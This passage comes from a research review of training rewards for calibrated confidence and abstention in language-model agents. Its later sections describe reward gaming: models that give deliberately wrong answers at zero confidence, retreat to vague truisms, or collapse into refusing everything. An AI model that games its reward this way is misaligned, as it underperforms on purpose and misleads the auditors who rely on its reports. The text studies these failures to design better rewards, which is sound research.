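which equals $p$ only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. In that case, writing $\beta$ for both, the reward is $(1+\beta)y - \beta(q-y)^2$. This is the weighted reward with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$, multiplied by a constant. MSCR is therefore either a rescaled version of the weighted reward or not proper.

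The results for Qwen2.5-3B follow, again as accuracy, calibration error and AUROC. The agents had trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but not on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions.

| Reward | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 43.1% / 0.528 / 0.600 | 27.4% / 0.699 / 0.599 | 34.8% / 0.610 / 0.702 |
| RLCR ($\lambda = 1$) | 22.3% / 0.091 / 0.941 | 24.3% / 0.148 / 0.902 | 21.2% / 0.027 / 0.983 |
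| Weighted ($\lambda = 1/3$) | 44.5% / 0.307 / 0.677 | 28.5% / 0.329 / 0.651 | 35.8% / 0.203 / 0.740 |
| MSCR | 45.5% / 0.303 / 0.699 | 29.2% / 0.286 / 0.688 | 36.6% / 0.192 / 0.763 |

RLCR has by far the best calibration, but it halves accuracy on Natural Questions. The researchers attribute this drop to reward hacking. MSCR maintains accuracy and roughly halves the calibration error on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Two larger models improved less on those datasets but substantially on SimpleQA Verified, where Qwen3-4B's error fell from 0.287 to 0.106.

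On Natural Questions, MSCR's Brier score with Qwen2.5-3B is 0.303, which is worse than the 0.248 the lazy agent would get by always stating 45.5%. All three models trained with MSCR do worse than the lazy agent on both training datasets. On SimpleQA Verified they do better, scoring 0.106 to 0.191 against about 0.24 for the lazy agent. Training has taught these agents something about which answers to trust, but their stated confidence on questions from the training datasets is still too high to use as a probability.

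The Brier scores are also nearly identical to the calibration errors, as happens when an agent reports almost nothing but confidences of 0 and 100. That would fit the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found, since Xuan and colleagues used GRPO. Running the same experiment without the division would be an easy way to test this.

Some of the learning carried over to new tools. When a live web search replaced the Wikipedia copy, the agents trained with MSCR had lower calibration errors than those trained only for correctness. For Qwen3-4B, the error was 0.034 rather than 0.140. But two of the three agents were worse than before at separating right answers from wrong ones. A separately trained agent that used code reduced its calibration error on MATH-500 from 0.151 to 0.057. Its error on AIME 2024 was still 0.573, because it was right only a fifth of the time and remained highly confident.

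All these agents have 3 to 7 billion parameters and give short answers that a program can check. None of them is an interpretability agent, and no published experiment appears to have trained one with a proper scoring rule.

A simple first trial could use secret-word models. Researchers could keep an oracle's answers fixed, train only its stated confidence, and test it on words absent from training. The training would be worthwhile only if the confidence stated in a single output separated right answers from wrong ones as well as agreement across 20 outputs does.

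## Rewarding abstention

When an agent states its confidence, someone else has to decide which claims to act on. The agent can also withhold a claim itself when its evidence is too weak. To teach this, training has to reward abstaining more than a poor guess and less than a good answer. The evidence on such training again comes from tasks other than interpretability, such as question answering, logic puzzles and web search.

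### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, start from a threshold $t$, the lowest probability of being right at which a reader would want an answer. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

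$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive when $p$ is above $t$ and negative when $p$ is below $t$. Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above $t$.

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), mistakenly gives this penalty as 2. Suppose an agent is considering whether to claim that an MLP detects the letter x. If the claim has a 60% chance of being right, the agent would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by making it, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it should make the claim. A reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentives.

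Kalai and colleagues designed this reward for evaluations that include the scoring rule in the question. They tested it on four frontier models with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that models responded even less to announced penalties. The 11 models they tested typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, with penalties as high as 100. As with I-CALM, announcing the payoffs was not enough, which is a reason to try training models with those payoffs.

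### From one threshold to a scoring rule

Different readers need different thresholds. An auditor choosing which component to examine next might accept claims with 50% confidence, while one about to report a hidden objective might require 95%. If the agent states its confidence $q$ in each claim, readers can ignore claims with $q$ below their own threshold $t$.

To train for all these readers at once, average the threshold reward over every $t$, giving each threshold a weight $w(t)$. Thresholds above $q$ lead to abstention and contribute nothing, so the expected average is

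$$\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{p-t}{1-t}\,dt .$$

The integrand is positive for thresholds below $p$ and negative above it, so raising $q$ increases the integral until $q$ reaches $p$ and decreases it afterwards. For any positive weight, the reward is therefore highest when the agent states the true probability, which makes it a strictly proper scoring rule.

The weight $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives a familiar result. A right answer earns

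$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 2q - q^2 = 1-(1-q)^2,$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2 .$$

Both equal the RLCR reward, $y-(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same formula by rescaling the threshold reward so that a wrong answer always receives a reward of $-1$, then averaging over thresholds with equal weight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces the underlying mathematics to papers from 1966 and 1989.

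Other weights change which mistakes the score penalizes most while keeping honesty optimal. For example, *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows that the logarithmic score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adjusts the weights to penalize particular mistakes by agents more heavily.

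Wu and colleagues tried both forms of the reward on Qwen3-4B with mathematics problems. For the first, they drew a random threshold for each question, stated it in the prompt, and applied the matching penalty. The model barely adjusted its refusals to the stated threshold, and it refused too often even at $t=0$, where wrong guesses carry no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model on varying penalties stated in the prompt, and it responded only weakly to them.

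The second version, in which the model states a confidence and earns the averaged reward, worked much better. The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. (The calibration error here is a smoothed version that needs no groups.)

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained for correctness, asked for a number | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
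| Model trained on the averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Value network from correctness training | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |

PPO, the training algorithm, also trains a value network to predict the final reward from the text so far. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this prediction estimates the probability of being right.

The model's confidence estimates transferred only partly to factual questions, which the training did not include. Training raised the AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704, but the model was right only 5.8% of the time and its calibration error was 0.459. Its Brier score was 0.341, worse than the 0.055 it would have scored by always stating 5.8% confidence. If a reader accepted only claims with a stated confidence above 75%, far fewer than 75% of them would be correct.

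### What fixed rewards do

A simpler method fixes the reward for abstaining throughout training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a fixed reward $r$ for "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p-1$ on average, which is more than abstaining earns only when $p$ is above $(1+r)/2$. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell gives the share of questions that the model got right, got wrong and declined.

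| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no option to abstain | – | 46.8% / 53.2% / – | 67.5% / 32.5% / – |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

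With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen made about a third as many errors as before, and 82% of the answers it still gave were right. The same reward made Granite abstain on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the difference between the models is far larger.

By contrast, Granite declined only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears among the sampled answers, and after training with a reward of −0.25 the model still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then replaced a random 30% of the answers in a set of examples with "I don't know", fine-tuned the model on them, and trained it with a reward of −0.5. After this, it declined 39% of the problems, while its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its right answers from 46% to 35%.

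Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer instead. On competition mathematics, a penalty of 10 cut the wrong answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 11.4% to 2.75%. The model declined to answer 34% of the problems, and its right answers fell from about 89% to 63%, so it gave up roughly three right answers for each error it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if the harm and benefit are similar.

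They also compared these models with an RLCR-style model that abstains when its stated confidence is too low. The RLCR-style model did equally well when errors carried no penalty and worse when they did. If the reader's threshold is known in advance, training for that threshold may therefore be better than training a model to state a general-purpose confidence.

### A different reward for each question

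Search agents resemble interpretability agents more closely, since they gather evidence before they answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, train such agents with a method called AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning). A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reward for declining depends on the question. The researchers first measure how often an agent that never abstains gets the question right. If that share is $p_0$, the reward for declining is

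$$1 - p_0^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. They treat any $p_0$ below 0.05 as 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.2$, declining a question that the earlier agent answered correctly 5% of the time earns 0.45, while declining one with a 90% success rate earns 0.02. A further adjustment lowers these rewards when the agent declines more questions than expected and raises them when it declines fewer.

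The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, learned from 5,000 example searches before reinforcement learning. The results are averages over three sets of questions that require combining several facts.

| Reward for declining | Right | Declined | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.2 for every question | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| 0.4 for every question | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
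| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL gave more right answers than a fixed reward of 0.2, and its answers were slightly more reliable.

This reward has a serious drawback for interpretability, because it depends on how hard the question usually is and not on what happened in the current run. Suppose an agent's experiments on a usually easy component go badly and leave it with a 30% chance of being right. Declining earns about 0.02 and guessing earns 0.3 on average, so the agent should guess. On a usually hard component, where declining earns 0.45, an agent with better evidence and a 40% chance of being right should decline. An auditor reading "I can't tell" would therefore learn more about the component's usual difficulty than about the experiments.

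*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates question difficulty during training. It uses rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and increases the advantage of abstentions when most of the other answers sampled for the same question are wrong. This beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

### Naming what is missing

An agent that abstains would be more useful if it named the experiment that would settle the question, because a bare "I can't tell" gives an auditor little to act on. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to do something similar. One of its problems asks for $x^2+y$ without defining $y$, and the model should decline and point out that $y$ is missing.

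When a question has no answer, the model earns 0.3 for declining to answer, and another 0.7 if a second model judges that its explanation matches a reference. When a question has an answer, the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for declining. Correct formatting earns an extra point in both cases. Before this training, the model learned from 4,600 worked examples, some of which show how to decline and explain why.

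| Training | Right, answerable | Declined, answerable | Declined, unanswerable | Named the missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Without the reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Without the cost of declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

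The model went from almost never identifying the missing information to identifying it on more than half of the unanswerable questions. Most of this improvement came from the worked examples and from learning when to decline. The reward for explanations added only about five points. Without the worked examples, the model declined almost as often but named the missing information 8.5% of the time.

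This reward teaches a model to recognise unanswerable questions rather than its own ignorance. If a question has an answer, a wrong guess earns 0 and declining earns −1, so guessing scores higher however little the model knows. An interpretability agent trained this way would lose a point for admitting that its experiments on an explainable component had failed.

The method could still suit cases where researchers know that the available tools cannot answer the question. For example, an agent limited to prompting could not tell Kane and colleagues' misbehaving models from their controls. It should decline to say which model misbehaves, and the reference explanation would name the parameter-training test that does distinguish them.

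### How training collapses into abstention

Granite's total abstention is an example of a wider problem. Suppose an agent trains with $t = 0.75$ and makes eight runs on each target. Half the targets are easy, and its explanations of them are right 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it is right 20% of the time. Answering earns an average of 0.6 on easy targets and −2.2 on hard ones. The best policy answers only the easy ones and earns 0.3 overall. Training can miss it in the following way:

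1. At first the agent answers everything and earns −0.8 on average. It can't yet tell easy targets from hard ones, so updates that discourage answers on hard targets also discourage them on easy ones.
2. Answers become rare everywhere. Once the agent answers only 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight runs contain nothing but abstentions.
3. In such a group, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the update vanishes.
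4. The agent keeps abstaining, although answering the easy targets would still earn 0.6 each.

The average reward rises from −0.8 to 0 during training, so the agent appears to be improving. A researcher would notice the problem only by tracking how often the agent answers.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse this collapse mathematically. They write the probability of answering as $a = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a number that the model computes from the question. The effect of a small change in $v$ on the expected reward is

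$$a(1-a)\,\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

As $a$ approaches 0, so does this expression, whatever the value of $p$.

Developers often add a penalty, based on a measure called KL divergence, for drifting away from the original model. One might expect it to pull the agent back towards answering. But if $v_0$ is the original model's value of $v$, the strength of the pull is proportional to

$$a(1-a)\,(v_0 - v),$$

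which contains the same vanishing factor. For a model that originally answered 90% of questions, the pull is about 60 times weaker when it answers 0.1% of them than when it answers half.

Within the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses reward on average, which means that average accuracy is below the threshold.
- The decision to answer different questions depends on shared parts of the model, so hard questions can suppress answers to easy ones.
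- Abstention is an action that the model samples during training.

Their experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on a mixture of trivia questions chosen to satisfy the first condition. The researchers tracked 500 questions the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. In control runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

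A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, longer than most researchers would wait, and then partly recovered, so collapse need not be permanent.

The first condition also fits other teams' results. Granite's accuracy of 46.8% was below the thresholds of 50% and 65%, at which it mostly or entirely stopped answering. Qwen's starting accuracy of 67.5% was above both. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on logic puzzles, a model trained without penalties was right about 84% of the time. At that accuracy, answering everything would break even with a penalty of 5 but lose reward with a penalty of 10. Models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 learned to decline mainly the hard puzzles. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% before falling back to 10%, and with a penalty of 20 the model abstained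 on everything. However, meeting the condition does not always lead to collapse. The mathematics model trained with a penalty of 10 narrowly met it and did not collapse.

Activation oracles would easily meet this condition. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, so if it always answered, it would earn −2.16 per question at $t=0.75$. HyVE's accuracy of 67% to 79% is close to the 75% threshold, and some versions would fall below it.

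GRPO also weakens the penalty for wrong answers when answers are rare, because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one run in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, earning 0. If the answer is wrong, it earns −3 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so its advantage is −2.65. If it is right, it earns 1 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its advantage is +2.65. The two advantages are equal in size, as if the penalty were 1 instead of 3, and the threshold for answering falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Training then encourages claims that have a 60% chance of being right. Removing the division restores the intended penalty but does not prevent collapse, since the 1.5-billion-parameter runs collapsed under an algorithm without this division.

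### Keeping the agent answering

Che and colleagues' repair is to remove abstention from training. The agent always answers and reports a confidence $q$, and a reader or program withholds answers below the threshold afterwards. With the weight they use in their experiments, the reward is

$$R = 2y + 1 - (q-y)^2 ,$$

which averages $1 + p + p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The agent still does best by stating $q = p$. Apart from constants, this is the weighted reward that Xuan and colleagues tested, with $\lambda = 1/2$. Raising $p$ always increases it, even when $p$ is near 0, where RLCR's incentive to improve disappears. With no weight on correctness at all, the agent could gain by answering hard questions wrongly on purpose.

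The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same mixture of questions rose from 43% to 69%. The share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy of 94% and a Brier score of 0.05. However, the confidence came from a small probe that reads the model's activations after the question. Che and colleagues did not train the model to write its confidence in words, though experiments with RLCR and by Wu and colleagues suggest that this can work.

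Teaching the skill before rewarding abstention may also help. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues started reinforcement learning without first training the agent on the example searches, it declined 99.9% of questions for a fixed reward of 0.05. With that training, it declined only 44%, even for a reward of 0.8. Getting a reward by searching takes many steps, while declining takes one, so an unskilled agent finds the small reward for declining first. The same would probably apply to an agent that has to write and debug patching experiments.

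### Abstain or run another experiment

A tool-using agent that is unsure can also look for more evidence. For example, suppose its claim that an attention head averages over the positions so far has a 60% chance of being right. With $t = 0.75$, making the claim now earns −0.6 on average, while abstaining earns 0.

Suppose, as before, that one more patching experiment would move the probability to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chances. At 0.9, the agent makes the claim and earns (0.9 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.6 on average. At 0.3, it abstains and earns 0. Its expected reward before seeing the result is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. The agent should run the experiment if doing so deducts less than 0.3 from its reward (0.05, for example), and abstain without running it if the deduction is larger (0.4, for example).

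An experiment has value here only if it could change what the agent does. One that moved the probability from 0.6 to either 0.7 or 0.5 would be worth nothing alone, since the agent would abstain either way, but it could still be worth running as a first step. Suppose that, after reaching 0.7, the agent could run a second experiment that leads to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chances. The second experiment is worth 0.3 at that point, and the agent gets there half the time, so the plan is worth 0.15 before any deduction for running experiments. The plan takes 1.5 experiments on average, so it is worthwhile if the deduction for each is less than 0.1. An agent that looked only one experiment ahead would miss this plan.

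Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply the same comparison to written reasoning. At each token, a small probe estimates the probability that the model will eventually reach the right answer, and the model stops when this falls below the reward for abstaining. Phi-3 correctly answered 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When it abstained on 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods they tested. The probe estimates the chance of success if the model carries on, but it does not compare possible next steps, as an agent choosing an experiment would have to.

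*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent weigh the expected benefit of asking a user another question against the burden on the user. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds. *CaRT* (2025) trains agents to choose after each step between gathering more information and giving a final answer. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), each exploratory action shrinks the reward for eventual success by a fixed percentage. This penalty would not suit an agent that can abstain. An expected reward of 0.3, shrunk by a fixed percentage, is still more than the 0 that abstaining earns, so the agent would keep experimenting as long as any test might help. Subtracting a fixed amount for each experiment avoids this.

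All these calculations depend on the agent predicting how informative an experiment will be, and nobody appears to have measured how well interpretability agents do that. Penalizing each experiment also makes the agent more likely to collapse into always abstaining, because an unskilled agent's experiments rarely help and it can avoid the penalty by abstaining immediately.

Requiring the agent to answer and state its confidence would avoid the collapse and still reward useful experiments, but less strongly. The experiment worth 0.3 at a threshold of 0.75 adds only 0.09 to the RLCR reward, which averages over all thresholds, including many at which the result would change nothing. An agent trained with RLCR would skip the experiment if running it reduced the reward by 0.2. Researchers who know roughly which threshold their readers will use could give nearby thresholds more weight in the scoring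 rule, but they should keep some weight on all the others. When Che and colleagues made the Brier score flat below the threshold, the agent again had no training signal there, and its decisions were no better and sometimes worse.

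## How confidence and abstention rewards are gamed

When an agent collapses into abstention, training has failed to find the policy that earns the most reward. Training can also go wrong when it does find that policy, because the reward can favour reports that nobody wants. An agent may score best by deliberately giving wrong answers or by making claims too vague to be false. It may also learn to write whatever its grader tends to accept. The training experiments on these problems come from question answering and mathematics, while the evidence from interpretability concerns the graders.

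### Wrong answers on purpose

A scoring rule rewards an agent for predicting whether its claim is right, so the agent can score well by making a claim it knows is wrong and reporting no confidence in it. Suppose an oracle has a 60% chance of correctly naming a secret word. If it gives its best guess and states 60% confidence, its Brier penalty averages 0.24. If it writes gibberish and states 0%, the penalty is 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking* and shows which rewards prevent it.

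They consider rewards that pay $f(q)$ for a right answer and $g(q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence, and set three conditions:

- *Interpretability* (unrelated to the research field): $f$ rises with $q$ and $g$ falls, so confidence pays when the answer is right and costs when it is wrong.
- *Proper scoring*: an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns the most on average when the agent states $q = p$.
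- *Best effort*: the average reward of an honest agent, $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, rises with $p$.

Without the third condition, an agent can earn more reward by making deliberate errors and still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose honest answers earned more reward at 30% confidence than at 60%. An agent with a 60% chance of being right could answer properly half the time, write gibberish the other half, and always state 30% confidence. It would then be right 30% of the time, so it would collect the higher reward with zero calibration error.

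Tan and colleagues prove that a reward meeting the first two conditions needs checking at only one point. The slope of the honest agent's average reward is

$$f(p) - g(p) + \big[\,p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p)\,\big].$$

Proper scoring makes $q = p$ the best report, so the bracket is zero and the slope is $f(p) - g(p)$. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence, the slope is never negative and the agent cannot gain by being wrong more often.

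The theorem shows that any reward that averages over abstention thresholds passes the test. Every reward that passes is such an average plus a constant for right answers and a constant for wrong ones, with the first at least as large as the second.

### What doubling the penalty does

Consider the reward $y - k(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At zero confidence, a right answer earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe only if $k$ is at most 1. RLCR has $k = 1$ and sits exactly on the limit. With $k = 2$, an honest agent averages

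$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and 0.5. A deliberate error at zero confidence earns 0 and is therefore the better choice.

| Probability of being right | Honest answer, $k=1$ | Honest answer, $k=2$ | Deliberate error, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
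| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

The logarithmic score plus a point for correctness has the same flaw, but worse. A right answer stated with almost no confidence receives an enormous penalty, and a deliberately wrong answer scores better on average whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. Multiplying the logarithmic part by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, confines the problem to confidences below 1/203. Researchers can then remove it by disallowing confidences that low.

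Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. In HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two of each question's sources at random, which makes the question harder if either was relevant. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found cannot explain the results. Each cell gives accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions, except for the original HotpotQA, which has only hard questions.

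| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95% / 75% / 32% | 53% / 39% / 42% | 63% / 43% / 21% | 66% |
| Brier or logarithmic score only | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 94% / 70% / 27% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 20% / 6% / 2% | 65% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 95% / 75% / 32% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 23% / 10% | 65% |
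| RLCR | 95% / 75% / 31% | 51% / 38% / 40% | 63% / 42% / 20% | 65% |

With a scoring rule alone, the model stopped giving right answers. The harm from the doubled penalty was less obvious on HotpotQA-Modified. Accuracy was about a sixth lower than under the correctness reward on easy questions and more than half lower on hard ones, where deliberately wrong answers should increase the reward most. A researcher who looked only at average accuracy might mistake the drop for ordinary difficulty in training.

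The model did not always give up when doing so would have earned more reward. On hard BigMath problems, its accuracy was far below 50%, yet the doubled penalty barely changed it. On DeepMath-103K, the model gave up even on the easy problems. Tan and colleagues leave the reason open. Average accuracy may matter, as it does in the collapse into abstention. If a model is right on 45% of problems but cannot yet tell which ones, it loses reward on average by answering, so training may push it to give up on all of them.

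By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A reader would take this for an honest abstention, although the model might have had a 40% chance of being right if it had guessed. Forcing the model to guess after it abstains, as Zong and colleagues did, could help show which abstentions are honest.

The theorem also applies to Xuan and colleagues' search agent, whose accuracy on Natural Questions halved under RLCR. They blamed reward hacking, but under RLCR a deliberate error never earns more reward than an honest attempt. On hard questions, however, it loses very little reward. If giving up is easier to learn than searching well, that small loss may not be enough to keep the agent trying, which is a reason to prefer the smaller Brier penalty they also tried.

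### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

Rewards that pass Tan and colleagues' test all favour honesty, but they differ in what they charge for missing the true probability. If an agent states $q$ when the truth is $p$, its average loss is

$$\int_p^q (x-p)\,v(x)\,dx,$$

where $v(x)$ is a weight that depends on the reward. For RLCR the weight is constant, and overstating by 0.2 costs the same as understating by 0.2. If $v$ rises with $x$, overstating costs more, and if $v$ falls, understating does.

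Two of their rewards illustrate this. The "Brier-log hybrid" gives a reward of $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so its weight is $1/(1-x)$. "Overconfidence-4" has a weight proportional to $1/(1+4x)$. The table shows the average loss for a claim with a 60% chance of being right.

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.4 | Loss from stating 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
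| Overconfidence-4 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.038 | 0.077 |

A model that could always state the true probability would never incur these losses, so the lean would not affect it. Real models make errors, so the lean affects the confidence they report. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rewards from across this range, and overconfidence generally shrank from the top of the table to the bottom. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where many answers had an invalid format.

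An auditor who fears false alarms more than missed findings might prefer the hybrid, but it gives the agent less incentive to improve than RLCR does when $p$ is below about 0.8. At $p = 0.5$, the slope of the honest agent's reward with respect to $p$ is 0.69 with the hybrid and 1 with RLCR. This may be why Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath-103K problems was 33% with the hybrid and 51% with RLCR, even though the hybrid gives no incentive to err on purpose.

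### Claims too vague to be wrong

The theorem assumes someone else sets the question. An interpretability agent writing a report chooses its own claims, and it can raise $p$ by choosing safer ones. Under RLCR, an honest claim earns $p^2$ on average. If "This MLP responds to some property of the current token" has a 99% chance of being right, it earns 0.98. If "This MLP detects the letter x" has a 60% chance, it earns 0.36. The agent is honest in both cases, but training would teach it to write the first claim, which is true of almost any MLP.

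Rewarding abstention does not discourage vague claims. With a threshold of 0.75, a vague claim with a 99% chance of being correct earns (0.99 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.96 on average, while abstaining earns 0. An agent that learns to replace its doubtful claims with truisms would also do better on the usual measures, accuracy and probably calibration error.

Choosing a different $f$ and $g$ does not solve this problem. The best-effort condition requires the honest agent's reward to rise with $p$, so the safest claim earns the highest reward. Jakkli and colleagues found that untrained oracles already give many vague answers, but nobody appears to have measured whether a calibration reward makes an interpretability agent vaguer.

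The simplest remedy is to ask every agent the same question and give it a fixed list of answers. An agent that must assign the MLP to one of HyVE's five roles can improve its chance of being right only by understanding the MLP better. But a fixed list works only for questions researchers have thought to ask, and an audit for hidden behaviour is partly a search for the right question. Free-text answers can also be vague ("it detects a letter") unless the marking rule states how much detail they need.

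Another remedy pays only for information beyond the base rate. Suppose a share $b$ of comparable components fit the claim. The reward could be the agent's improvement in logarithmic score over someone who simply states $b$, which is $\ln(q/b)$ for a right claim and $\ln\frac{1-q}{1-b}$ for a wrong one. The terms in $b$ don't depend on the stated confidence, so the reward is still proper. If the vague claim is true of 99% of MLPs, stating 99% confidence in it now earns nothing. If the five roles are equally common, $b$ is 0.2, and naming a role with a 60% chance of being right earns

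$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.38 .$$

This reward fails Tan and colleagues' test. An agent that names a role it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, earns $\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22. That is more than it could expect from an honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. The agent earns this reward because ruling out a role is informative, but the reader wanted to know which role the component has.

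Multiplying the RLCR reward by $\ln(1/b)$ avoids this, because scaling a reward by a positive constant preserves all three conditions for any given claim. The vague claim then earns about 0.01 and the specific one 0.58. But the agent can still choose which claim to make, and one that fits a single component in 10,000 would earn 0.83 with only a 30% chance of being right. This reward may therefore lead the agent to make specific claims that are probably wrong instead of truisms. Someone would also have to estimate $b$ for each sentence, and the agent would gain by making a common property sound rare. These figures are calculations rather than experimental results, and no published experiment appears to have trained an interpretability agent with either reward.

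Researchers could also score the predictions that follow from an explanation. A second model uses the explanation to predict what the target does on new inputs, and a program compares the predictions with the target's behaviour. "Responds to some property of the current token" barely helps the second model, whereas "detects the letter x" lets it predict how the MLP will respond to each letter. The choice of inputs matters. GPT-4's description of a FIND function passed even though it put the function's one unusual feature in the wrong place, because few test inputs involved that feature. An explanation can also predict when a component is active but be wrong about how it affects the rest of the model, so catching that error requires scoring predictions about what happens when researchers intervene on the component.

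### Learning what the grader accepts

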